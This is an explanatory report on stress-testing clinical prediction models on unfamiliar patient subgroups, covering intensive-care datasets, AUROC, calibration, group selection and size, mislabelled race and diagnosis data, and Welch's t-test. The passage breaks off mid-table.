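# Subgroup stress tests for clinical prediction models

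## Clinical prediction models and unfamiliar patients

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital record to estimate a diagnosis or the probability of a future event, such as death in hospital. A subgroup stress test checks such a model on patients unlike those it learned from. Suppose a model has learned only from adults in intensive care and is then given a newborn's record. A healthy newborn's heart beats roughly 120 to 160 times a minute, a rate that would be worrying in a 60-year-old. Unless its developers built in a check, the model will apply what it learned from adults and return a probability with no sign that this patient is different.

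Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, set up this case with real hospital records. Their models use the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The data cover 14 clinical variables: three blood pressure readings, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood oxygen, the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, blood glucose, blood acidity, and four entries from the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside rating of consciousness. Each variable is a series of measurements over time, but the models need a fixed number of inputs. So the researchers took seven stretches of every series (all of it, then the first and last 10%, 25% and 50%) and computed six statistics on each: minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and the number of measurements. That makes 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features per stay, from which the models estimate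 the probability of death.

### The intensive-care datasets

Much of the research on this problem uses three public collections of de-identified American intensive-care records. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the oldest, MIMIC-III, which holds the records of 38,597 adults who entered critical care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. About 11.5% of the adults' hospital admissions ended in death. The dataset also includes 7,870 newborns from 2001 to 2008, whose records make the newborn test possible.

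Its successor, MIMIC-IV, comes from the same hospital but excludes anyone younger than 18 at their first visit (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*), so nobody can repeat the newborn test on it. The current version, released in October 2024, covers 2008 to 2022 and has 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). Since the two datasets share a hospital and several years, a result from one does not independently confirm a result from the other.

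eICU is independent of both. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, drew it from 208 hospitals across the United States, and the Boston hospital is not among them. It covers 2014 and 2015, with 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients.

### What a random test set hides

Developers usually divide their patients at random into three sets. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to calculate the score they publish. Ulmer and colleagues put 70% of stays in the training set and 15% in each of the validation and test sets. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, split a MIMIC-III cohort of the same size, 21,139 stays,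 into 14,681 for training, 3,222 for validation and 3,236 for testing.

Developers learn from the test score how well the model does on new patients from the same pool. But random shuffling gives the test set the same mix of patients as the training set. If the pool contains no newborns, the test set has none either. If 1% of the pool has a disease, those patients account for about 32 of those 3,236 test stays and, at the cohort's death rate of 13%, about four deaths, which is too few to say much about how well the model works for them.

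Average performance can hide a model's failures on a rare group even when the test set includes that group. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 patients, a model is right about 882 of the 980 patients with common conditions (90%) and 8 of the 20 with a rare disease (40%). Its overall accuracy is 89%. If it had been wrong about all 20, its overall accuracy would still have been 88.2%, and a reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect the failure. Meijerink and colleagues warn more generally that models with good overall performance are still likely to be unreliable on uncommon patients.

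The patients a hospital treats can differ from those its prediction model was trained on. *BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021), a public set of tests for models that use health records, lists several reasons. Women make up a growing share of patients at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. COVID-19 changed who came to hospital, how doctors treated them and what resources the wards had left. Vendors also sell ready-made models to hospitals whose patients and record-keeping were not represented in the training data.

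Researchers can address this by deliberately making the test set different from the training data. They remove a group of patients from the training data, train the model and then test it on this withheld group. They can withhold places in the same way. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026), which also predicts death in hospital, holds out each of six MIMIC-IV care units in turn for testing and divides the other five between training and two stages of adjustment. The model is built without data from the test unit's patients, which is closer to what happens when a hospital installs a model from somewhere else.

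### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

Researchers call patients in-distribution if they come from the same population as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a population whose features follow a different distribution. Ulmer and colleagues count a patient as OOD when p(x), the distribution of patient features x in the training population, differs from q(x), their distribution in the new population. Because the definition concerns populations, a single OOD patient may look ordinary. For example, a woman is OOD for a model trained only on men, even if all her readings could have come from a man.

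Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, adopt a further distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, based on how closely they resemble the training data. In intensive-care research, near-OOD patients typically belong to a subgroup of the same dataset, such as people with epilepsy, while far-OOD patients come from a different source. Zadorozhny and colleagues focus on near-OOD patients because they are more clinically relevant and harder to detect.

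A change in the distribution of the features is also called covariate shift, but researchers use the term inconsistently. Ulmer and colleagues use it for any difference between p(x) and q(x). They add that the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who introduced the term in a 2000 paper, meant something narrower, in which the relation of features to outcome, p(y|x), stays the same. The sentence that Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) quote from Shimodaira in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* mentions only the change in the inputs. But the narrower reading seems right, because Shimodaira's remedy was to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new population, and such weighting cannot correct for a change in p(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues found contradictory definitions in the literature, including one that defines covariate shift by a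 change in p(y|x), and they recommended the narrow version.

The difference matters for newborns. A heart rate of 140 is a bad sign in a resting adult but normal in a newborn, so the same reading indicates a different risk. Both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set this combination aside because they considered it rare and, in 2012, impossible to solve. But it is not unusual in a hospital, and the broad definition allows for it.

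Under this broad definition, almost any group a doctor could name counts as OOD, because it will differ from the remaining patients in some feature. Ulmer and colleagues therefore measured how different each group was, using Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups one feature at a time. The OOD label and the t-test results don't show whether the model's predictions get worse for a group.

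### AUROC and calibration

Plain accuracy is a poor measure when the outcome is uncommon. If 13% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 87% of the time but has no clinical value. Most of the research uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

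In an example with five patients, two died, and the model had given them risks of 0.7 and 0.3. The other three survived, with risks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient at 0.7 ranks above all three survivors, and the patient at 0.3 ranks above two of them, so the model orders five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. A model that scores below 0.5 tends to give survivors higher risks than patients who died.

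AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Dividing all five risks by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but the model then predicts an average risk of 3.4% for a group in which 40% died. The model has lost its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Avati and colleagues explain calibration with weather forecasts, where it should rain on about eight in ten of the days given an 80% chance of rain. A doctor deciding whether a 20% risk justifies an operation needs calibration at least as much as ranking.

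A common summary is the expected calibration error. Meijerink and colleagues sort patients into ten bins by predicted probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), and then compute

ECE = (1/N) × Σ N_k × |ȳ_k − ō_k|

where N is the number of patients, N_k the number in bin k, ȳ_k the mean predicted probability in that bin and ō_k the fraction who had the outcome. Suppose 80 patients have a mean predicted risk of 5% and 5% of them die, while another 20 have a mean predicted risk of 65% and only 35% die. The error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06. That looks respectable, although the model overstated the risk of every fifth patient by thirty points on average. This is an average too, and it can hide a subgroup just as accuracy can.

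AUROC can also measure how well a model's uncertainty score identifies unfamiliar patients. This score might be the amount of disagreement among several separately trained copies of the model. Researchers mix ordinary test patients with OOD patients, rank them all by uncertainty and calculate how often an OOD patient ranks above an ordinary one. If the five numbers above were uncertainty scores, and the patients at 0.7 and 0.3 were OOD newborns and the other three ordinary adults, the AUROC would again be 0.83, regardless of who lived or died. Because the two uses share the same arithmetic and are easy to confuse, this report calls the AUROC for ranking patients by outcome "prediction AUROC" and the one for telling OOD patients from in-distribution ones "detection AUROC". A detection AUROC below 0.5 means that the model is typically more confident about unfamiliar patients than familiar ones.

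### Failing, and failing without warning

A stress test must therefore check whether performance falls on the unfamiliar group and, if it does, whether the model signals that its predictions have become unreliable.

The predicted risk cannot signal that a patient is unfamiliar to the model. Meijerink and colleagues point out that a risk score expresses uncertainty about the outcome, but not necessarily uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. The same 13% risk of death may summarise hundreds of similar patients or be extrapolated to a patient unlike any in the training set. Zadorozhny and colleagues therefore treat detecting OOD patients in real time as a crucial safety check for any model in clinical use.

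The answers to the two questions can differ. When Avati and colleagues trained models on men and tested them on women, or the reverse, predictive performance did not drop and detection AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Ulmer and colleagues had counted the same inability to tell the sexes apart as a failure of their models. Avati and colleagues disagree, and their argument is stronger. A high detection AUROC is desirable only where performance drops. If the model works equally well for women, there is nothing to warn about, and doctors would just learn to ignore flags if every woman were flagged.

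The results for emergency admissions are worrying. When Ulmer and colleagues withheld these patients from training, the models predicted death less well for them than for patients in general. Emergencies make up most of the dataset, so withholding them also left the models with far less training data, which may account for part of the drop. The models' uncertainty scores identified these patients barely better than chance, so the poor predictions came with ordinary confidence. Ulmer and colleagues expect that in practice staff would take considerable time to notice the decline, because they would first have to treat several such patients, and the errors could have done harm by then.

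Avati and colleagues trained seven kinds of model on adults and tested them on newborns. The prediction AUROC ranged from 0.12 to 0.95 depending on the algorithm. These figures are probably unstable because newborn deaths were rare in the data, but the spread is still a good reason not to generalise from a single model.

Both questions remain open in newer work and with other kinds of data. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict cancer survival from CT scans, varies the scanner settings between training and test images. The models performed notably worse when the settings changed, and standard detection methods, designed for classification, could fail to detect the change.

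## Choosing patient groups: criteria and size

A useful stress test withholds a group of patients that a hospital might start treating after the model was built, although researchers could select patients by almost anything in the record, including the day of the week they were admitted. Ulmer and colleagues chose their groups with help from medical professionals, and Meijerink and colleagues matched each of theirs to a change that could happen in a hospital.

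Withholding a demographic group from the training data simulates using the model in a new population. Removing all Black patients, for example, simulates building a model where few Black patients live and then using it where many do. Withholding an admission type simulates a new referral rule. For example, a hospital might start sending patients to intensive care after a type of surgery when they used to go to another ward. Meijerink and colleagues simulated this by withholding either the elective (planned) admissions or the emergency and urgent ones. They also withheld everyone with a particular diagnosis, such as epilepsy or a pancreatic disorder, to simulate a disease that is new, or new to that ward.

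Withholding every member of a group from training is more extreme than most real situations. Few hospitals have treated only men, and a real training set would usually contain at least some members of the group. A good result is therefore stronger evidence that the model will work than a bad result is that it will fail. The test can also be too easy, because the withheld epilepsy patients had the same doctors and equipment as everyone else, which would not be true in a pandemic. Researchers can also let an algorithm search for groups, as *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does with chest X-rays.

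### Static criteria, dynamic criteria and new diseases

Zadorozhny and colleagues start from a model's inclusion and exclusion criteria, the rules for which patients it is meant for. Their example comes from the intensive care unit of Amsterdam University Medical Center, where the task is to predict whether a patient who leaves the unit will die or return within seven days. The eligible patients are those on their last day in the unit. Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend testing three families of groups:

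- **Static criteria** concern characteristics such as age or race. Newborns fall outside the static criteria of a model for adults.
- **Dynamic criteria** concern a clinical status that can change, such as treatment or length of stay. The Amsterdam groups include patients on a ventilator, patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure, and patients who are still days away from discharge.
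- **New disease** covers illnesses that are missing or rare in the training data. The Amsterdam example is confirmed and suspected COVID-19.

With dynamic criteria, the same person can be ineligible on Monday and eligible on Friday. These groups therefore test for use of the model on the right patient at the wrong time, a mistake that a split by age or sex would miss. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, preferred fixed characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, admission type and first care unit, because they thought these better represent the shifts hospitals see in practice. The right choice probably depends on how staff use the model. A model that runs automatically 48 hours after admission is hard to run on the wrong day, but if doctors can open a discharge model whenever they like, some will open it too early.

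Zadorozhny and colleagues describe two ways to build a group. The first uses patients whom the criteria already exclude. Researchers train one model on the eligible patients and use it to score every excluded group, so they don't have to remove anyone from the training set. The newborn test uses this method, because the adult cohort never included newborns. The second method is for when there are too few excluded patients. Researchers withhold eligible patients from training instead, and train a new model for each group.

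Excluded patients are easier to use, but some have no outcome to check a prediction against. For example, patients who died in the Amsterdam unit were never discharged, so they could not die or return after discharge. Researchers can still check whether a novelty score flags such patients, but they can't measure whether the predictions got worse.

The Amsterdam groups range in size from 4 (patients who died in the unit and had an autopsy) to 15,374 (patients on a ventilator). The larger number apparently counts days, since the dataset has 15,753 patients but 58,142 rows, one for each day of a stay. Ten days from one patient carry less information than one day from each of ten patients, so the ventilator group is effectively smaller than 15,374.

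### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Azizmalayeri and colleagues distinguished near-OOD from far-OOD patients only by whether they came from the same dataset as the training patients. In one near-OOD test, they trained models on patients older than 70 and treated the dataset's other patients as OOD. In the far-OOD tests, they used eICU patients for models trained on MIMIC-IV, and vice versa.

A group's origin usually, but not always, indicates how closely it resembles the training data. Newborns in MIMIC-III are near-OOD by origin because they come from the same hospital and dataset as the adults, but they differ physically from adults far more than American adults differ from one another.

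Being "far" from the training data also doesn't always make predictions worse. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted MIMIC-III and eICU patients together, the two datasets hardly overlapped, yet models trained on one predicted death well on the other. Their features include the number of times staff measured each variable, so different recording habits may be enough to separate the datasets even if the patients are similar.

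Near-OOD groups are better for isolating the effect of a change in patients, because the hospital and its equipment stay the same. Far-OOD tests more closely resemble using a model at another hospital, where both the patients and the records differ.

### Withholding a large group

In the MIMIC-III cohort that Meijerink and colleagues used, 18,299 of the 21,139 stays (87%) were emergency or urgent. Withholding them leaves only 2,840 elective stays for training.

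A control can separate the effect of this lost data from the effect of unfamiliar patients. Researchers set aside some emergency patients for testing and train three models: one on all the remaining patients, one on only the elective patients, and one on a random sample of the remaining patients the same size as the elective group. They then test all three on the emergency patients they set aside. Suppose the AUROC is 0.85 for the full training set, 0.81 for the random sample and 0.74 for elective patients only. Of the total drop of 0.11, 0.04 comes from having less data and 0.07 from having no emergency patients in the training set.

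The random sample should match the elective training data in the number of deaths as well as the number of patients. Only 3.4% of the elective patients died, so the elective training data contain at most 97 deaths, while a random sample of 2,840 stays from the whole cohort would contain about 376. A model trained on about four times as many deaths has an advantage unrelated to emergencies. Researchers should also draw the random sample several times, because any one small sample may give an unusually good result by chance. Ulmer and colleagues report no such control for their emergency result.

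The emergency label seems to mean something different in eICU than in MIMIC-III. Every MIMIC-III stay is either elective or emergency/urgent, but the two groups together account for only about a fifth of eICU patients. eICU may therefore be a poor substitute, even though withholding its emergencies would remove little training data (the equivalent of 2.8% of the training set).

A stress test can also change the mix of patients instead of removing a group. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) varied the proportions of men and women, or of younger and older patients, in the training data and tested the models on a balanced set. The models did best on younger patients whatever the age mix, so a shortage of older patients in training can't be the main reason the models did worse on them.

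### Testing on a small group

A small group barely dents the training set, but it gives an imprecise estimate of performance. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which is roughly how far the estimate would typically move if researchers drew another sample of the same size:

SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n₁ × n₀) }

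Here θ is the AUROC, n₁ the number of patients who died and n₀ the number who survived. Q₁ is the probability that two random patients who died both have higher predicted risks than a random survivor. Q₂ is the probability that a random patient who died has a higher predicted risk than both of two random survivors. Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how the model's scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the distribution matters little in practice and that the simple approximations Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ) give slightly cautious results.

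Take a group of 300 patients, of whom 39 died (13%), and an AUROC of 0.80. Then:

- Q₁ = 0.80/1.20 = 0.667 and Q₂ = 1.28/1.80 = 0.711
- the top of the fraction is 0.16 + 38 × 0.0267 + 260 × 0.0711 = 19.66
- the bottom is 39 × 261 = 10,179
- SE = √(19.66/10,179) = 0.044

The 95% interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.044, or about 0.71 to 0.89. If the same model scores 0.85 on ordinary patients, this test can't distinguish a serious drop from no drop.

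The small number of deaths is the main limit on precision. Having ten times as many survivors and the same 39 deaths would only reduce the standard error from 0.044 to 0.043, while having twice as many deaths and the same number of survivors would reduce it to 0.032. Quadrupling both groups would halve it to 0.022.

The table applies the formula to seven of Meijerink and colleagues' groups. The numbers of deaths follow from the death rates they report. The last column assumes that the AUROC is 0.80 and that the whole group is available for testing.

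| Group | Stays | Deaths | Stays left after withholding | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency or urgent admission | 18,299 | 2,708 | 2,840 | 0.005 |
| Acute or unspecified renal failure | 4,275 | 928 | 16,864 | 0.009 |
| Elective admission | 2,840 | 97 | 18,299 | 0.027 |
| Hypertension with complications | 2,274 | 343 | 18,865 | 0.015 |
| Epilepsy, convulsions | 965 | 148 | 20,174 | 0.023 |
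| Hispanic/Latino | 679 | 55 | 20,460 | 0.037 |
| Pancreatic disorders (not diabetes) | 319 | 45 | 20,820 | 0.041 |

The elective group has almost three times as many stays as the epilepsy group but gives a less precise estimate, because fewer of its patients died. Hypertension with complications is a good compromise because withholding it removes about a tenth of the data, and its 343 deaths are enough to estimate the AUROC to within about three points either way.

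Wide intervals make it easy to mistake a lack of evidence for equal performance. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for patients under 40, falling to 0.87 for those aged 85 and over. The intervals overlapped in 20 of its 21 comparisons between subgroups, and the paper presents the results as descriptive, claiming neither equality nor disparity. I think that caution is right. Even when intervals overlap, the difference can be statistically significant. If two independent estimates each have a standard error of 0.02, their intervals overlap until the estimates are 0.078 apart, but a direct test finds a significant difference once they are 0.056 apart.

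Hanley and McNeil's formula covers only the luck of which patients are in the test group. The model is also a product of luck, because a different training sample of the same size would have produced a different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separate the two:

total variance = variance due to the model + variance due to the test sample

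The first part is how much the measured performance would vary across the models that could have come out of development. The second is the sampling error that validation studies normally report, averaged over those models. In the case study, which used one model and one test sample, the first part made up 12% to 78% of the total, depending on the measure. Its share was lowest for the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, and highest for the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. For the calibration slope, collecting more test patients would have helped much less than developing the model on more data.

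Group size affects two sources of uncertainty in a stress test. A small group increases the uncertainty from the test sample. Withholding a large group leaves less training data, which tends to increase the uncertainty from training, and the usual confidence interval leaves that uncertainty out. Researchers still planning a study can at least choose the test sample size in advance. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) describes calculations that also work within subgroups, with a target precision for minority groups.

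### Intersecting groups

A model might work for women and Black patients overall but fail for Black women. Raumanns and colleagues criticise skin-lesion research for typically treating sex and age as if they were independent. They chose their training images with linear programming, which finds the best selection under fixed constraints, so that they could control sex and age together and include the intended proportion of, for example, older men.

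Groups quickly become small when characteristics are combined. In the MIMIC-III cohort, 45% of stays are by women, 9.5% by Black patients and 4.6% by people with epilepsy or convulsions. If these characteristics were independent, there would be about 41 stays by Black women with epilepsy or convulsions. If five of those stays ended in death and the AUROC were 0.80, the standard error would be 0.12 and the 95% interval would run from 0.56 to 1.04, beyond the maximum possible AUROC of 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that symmetric intervals fail in such cases. An exact method would keep the interval within the possible range, but the interval would still be too wide to be useful.

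Groups also overlap, which makes results hard to interpret. Someone can have both epilepsy and renal failure, so withholding patients with one diagnosis also removes some patients with the other. In the 2026 prognosis study, AUROC tended to be lower in subgroups where the outcome was more common (correlation −0.78, excluding Hispanic patients). Part of an apparent effect of age may therefore be due to how ill the patients were.

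### Unreliable labels for race

All this depends on the record putting patients in the right group, which it often fails to do for race. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked parents about their children's race and found that the record matched their answers exactly in only 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the health system. At the academic medical center in *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, 13% of the 117 patients surveyed gave a different race from the one on record.

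These errors undermine the attempt to withhold a group from training. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which records identified 70.9% of the patients who reported that they were Black and wrongly labelled 1.2% of the others as Black. If the MIMIC-III cohort has the same error rates, about 220 of the 2,016 stays recorded as Black would be those of patients who are not Black, and about 740 stays by Black patients would remain in the training data under another label. The model would have been trained on many patients from the group that was meant to be withheld, and the test would probably understate any drop in performance. In addition, about 14% of stays in the cohort fall into none of the four ethnic groups that Meijerink and colleagues tested.

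Mislabelling can also distort a gap between groups in a direction that is hard to predict. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* compared rates of severe childbirth complications in Florida. Statewide, the errors inflated the rate for American Indian and Alaska Native women and made little difference for other groups. Within individual hospitals, they appeared to make the rates too low, especially for Hispanic women.

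### Diagnosis codes assigned at discharge

Meijerink and colleagues identified diseases by ICD-9 codes, the standard diagnosis codes that American hospitals used until 2015. Hospitals assign these codes mainly for billing, and *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that they can overstate or understate what a patient had. An emergency patient's codes may cover only the complaint that brought them in, while other inpatients' codes may also include chronic conditions.

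A missing code is often a bigger problem than a wrong one. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* found that 94% of admissions coded as type 2 diabetes met the diagnostic criteria, but about one in five admissions that met them had no code. *Administrative health data validity* checked the codes for 17 conditions against patients' charts and found that in 2022 they captured from 3.0% to 89.7% of true cases, depending on the condition. As with race, patients without the code stay in the training data. Differences in coding may also help explain why hypertension with complications is equivalent to 10.8% of the training set in MIMIC-III but 1.2% in eICU.

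Hospitals also finalise diagnosis codes only after discharge, and MIMIC doesn't record when a diagnosis was made. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from the codes alone. They reached misleadingly high AUROCs of about 0.97 because the codes included entries such as brain death and palliative care. Of the 92 published models they reviewed that predicted an outcome of the same stay, 37 used diagnosis codes as inputs.

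When a stress test uses codes only to sort patients into groups, the model doesn't get this hindsight, but the groups are still chosen with it. Meijerink and colleagues' models predict from the first 48 hours, while a code for acute renal failure also covers patients whose kidneys failed in the second week. The group therefore includes patients selected partly because they later got worse. Its death rate is 21.7%, against 13.2% for the whole cohort, and withholding it from training removes a fifth of the stays but a third of the deaths. A poor result might then reflect the loss of so many deaths from training, or the difficulty of predicting for patients who deteriorate late, as much as anything specific to kidney failure.

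Long-standing conditions such as epilepsy are better candidates, because doctors usually know about them when the patient arrives. Ramadan and colleagues make the same distinction and accept that chronic diagnoses carried over from earlier visits are known at the time of prediction. A new disease can't be tested this way before it appears, because it has no patients and no diagnosis code. For example, the ICD had no code for COVID-19 until 2020.

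## Welch's t-test as a measure of difference between groups

Once researchers have chosen a group to withhold, they need to know how much its patients differ from those left in the training data. Ulmer and colleagues measured this by running Welch's t-test on every feature and reporting the share of features that differed.

### The test, with one feature worked by hand

Any two groups of patients will have slightly different average heart rates by chance. A t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. Welch's version is

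t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where x̄ is a group's mean, s its standard deviation and n its number of patients. The average of n independent patients has a variance of about s²/n, and the variances of two independent averages add up, which gives the bottom of the fraction.

The further t is from zero, the harder it is to put the difference down to chance. How far is far enough depends on the degrees of freedom, ν, which reflect how precisely the data pin down the standard error. The Welch-Satterthwaite formula estimates them:

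ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [ (s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1) ]

The formula for the degrees of freedom in Welch's t-test comes from matching two variances. If the data are normally distributed, the estimate s²/n has variance 2(σ²/n)²/(n − 1), where σ is the true standard deviation. The groups are independent, so the variance of s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ is the sum of two such terms. A variance estimate with mean m and ν degrees of freedom has variance 2m²/ν. Setting this equal to the sum, solving for ν, and replacing the unknown true variances with the sample variances gives the formula.

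For a worked example, Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, describes 9,104 heart attack patients in Ontario. The 6,055 who went home without a statin prescription had an average heart rate on admission of 84.6 beats a minute (standard deviation 24.3). The 3,049 who received one averaged 81.7 (standard deviation 23.0). Then:

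- s₁²/n₁ = 24.3²/6,055 = 0.0975 and s₂²/n₂ = 23.0²/3,049 = 0.1735
- the standard error is √0.2710 = 0.521
- t = 2.9/0.521 = 5.57
- ν is about 6,400

With that many degrees of freedom, a t beyond ±2.58 has a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time if the true means were equal. A t of 5.57 would occur about once in 40 million times. Yet the difference is less than three beats a minute. With the same averages but a hundredth of the patients, t would be 0.56, and the difference would not be statistically significant.

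Student's t-test, the older version, assumes that both groups have the same variance and pools them into a single estimate. This hardly matters in the heart-rate example, because the standard deviations are close (Student's t is 5.47). It matters when the groups differ in both size and variance. Suppose 100 patients have a standard deviation of 2, the other 10,000 have a standard deviation of 1, and the true means are equal. The large group dominates the pooled estimate, so Student's standard error is 0.10 when it should be 0.20, and a test meant to have a 1% false positive rate has a rate of about 19%. If the small group has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, Student's standard error is twice what it should be, and the test misses real differences.

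Withheld groups are often much smaller than the rest of the training data, and there is no reason to expect equal variances. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend Welch's test as the default, because it controls false positives better when variances differ and loses little when they don't. De Winter disagrees in *Supplementary data for the paper Why psychologists should not default to Welch's*, finding it implausible that groups would often have equal means but unequal variances. Welch's test is the safer choice for stress tests, but how researchers use the p-values matters much more than which test they choose.

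### The share of differing features

Ulmer and colleagues tested whether each of their 588 features differed between a group and the remaining training data, and counted the features with p below 0.01. In MIMIC-III, the count was 185 (31%) for women and 411 (70%) for newborns.

Medical professionals helped to choose the groups, and the test came only afterwards, to check that the groups were "sufficiently different" from everyone else. The paper gives no cutoff for "sufficiently", so there was no share at which a group would have failed. Groups with shares near 30% went into the same experiments as the newborns.

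The measure at least ranks newborns first among the MIMIC-III groups. But adults with elective admissions come next at 64%, and they can't be nearly as unlike other adults as newborns are. The share is misleading because each feature counts only as different or not, so a gap of 50 beats a minute in heart rate counts the same as a gap of one beat.

A subgroup's averages can differ from those of other patients on a large share of features even when the patients overlap. The elective patients in eICU differed on 81% of features, more than the newborns did in MIMIC-III. Yet when Ulmer and colleagues plotted the eICU patients in two dimensions, the elective patients were scattered among the others.

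### Larger groups make smaller differences significant

Ulmer and colleagues scaled their features to a standard deviation of 1, which makes it easy to work out the smallest difference that reaches p < 0.01:

smallest significant difference = 2.58 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The table applies this to three groups in both datasets. It assumes that the test used only the training set (70% of stays, or 14,797 in MIMIC-III and 26,650 in eICU) and that each group makes up the same proportion of the training set as of the whole dataset. If the test used every member of a group, the thresholds would be up to a sixth lower.

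| Comparison | Dataset | Stays in group | Remaining stays | Smallest significant difference (standard deviations) | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | MIMIC-III | 6,657 | 8,140 | 0.043 | 30–31% |
| Women and men | eICU | 12,017 | 14,633 | 0.032 | 50% |
| Epilepsy, convulsions | MIMIC-III | 675 | 14,122 | 0.101 | 40% |
| Epilepsy, convulsions | eICU | 1,213 | 25,437 | 0.076 | 60% |
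| Hypertension with complications | MIMIC-III | 1,592 | 13,205 | 0.068 | 51% |
| Hypertension with complications | eICU | 317 | 26,333 | 0.146 | 39% |

A difference of 0.043 standard deviations is enough for a feature to count as different between the sexes. For heart rate in Austin's data, that is about one beat a minute, which is too small to matter clinically. The difference must be more than twice as large for a feature to count as different for the epilepsy group, so the shares of features that count as different for sex and for epilepsy can't be compared directly.

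All three comparisons have a higher share in the dataset where the threshold is lower. Some of this may be real, since the datasets come from different hospitals with different coding habits. But a rough calculation suggests that sample size explains much of the gap for sex. If the true differences between men and women across all the features follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a typical size of only 0.038 standard deviations would produce the 31% in MIMIC-III. The same differences would give a share of 43% in eICU only because it has more patients, which accounts for about 12 of the 19 percentage points between the datasets.

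In a dataset ten times the size of MIMIC-III, those differences would give a share of 73%. Men and women would then appear more different than newborns and adults, even though the underlying differences were the same. The true differences may not follow a normal distribution. A few large ones could produce the same 31% as many tiny ones, which is a good reason not to rely on the share.

### False positives and overlapping features

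If no feature truly differed between the groups, testing 588 features at p < 0.01 would give about six false positives on average (588 × 0.01 = 5.9). That is only 1% of the features, so false positives can't explain a result of 30%.

The average is six false positives per comparison however strongly the features are correlated, but correlation makes the number vary much more between comparisons. If the features were independent, nearly every comparison would have at least one false positive. At the opposite extreme, if the features from each clinical variable rose and fell together, about 87% of comparisons would have none, and most of the others would have 42.

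Each of the 14 clinical variables supplies 42 features, computed over overlapping stretches of time. For example, the first 10% of a patient's heart-rate readings are also part of the first 25%, the first 50% and the full series. If a group differs only in heart rate, all 42 heart-rate features may differ, which would add 7 percentage points to the share of features that differ.

Some of the 14 variables also overlap. Three measure blood pressure and supply 21% of the features. Four come from the Glasgow coma scale, one of which is the total of the other three, and they supply 168 features, or 29%. A group that differed from other patients only in level of consciousness could therefore score 29%. This may account for much of the epilepsy group's 40% in MIMIC-III, since both seizures and the drugs that treat them affect consciousness.

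Measurement counts make up 98 of the 588 features, so a group could differ on 17% of features just because staff checked its patients more often. This isn't a difference in health, but it may still affect a model that uses the counts as inputs.

It would be more informative to report how many of the 14 variables differ, and which ones. Ulmer and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss why models failed to recognise groups with high shares. They think it probably matters which features differ, as well as how many, because models learn to give some features more weight than others.

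### Equal means can hide different patients

Welch's test compares only averages, one feature at a time. Consider two groups in which half the patients have each of these combinations of heart rate and systolic blood pressure:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
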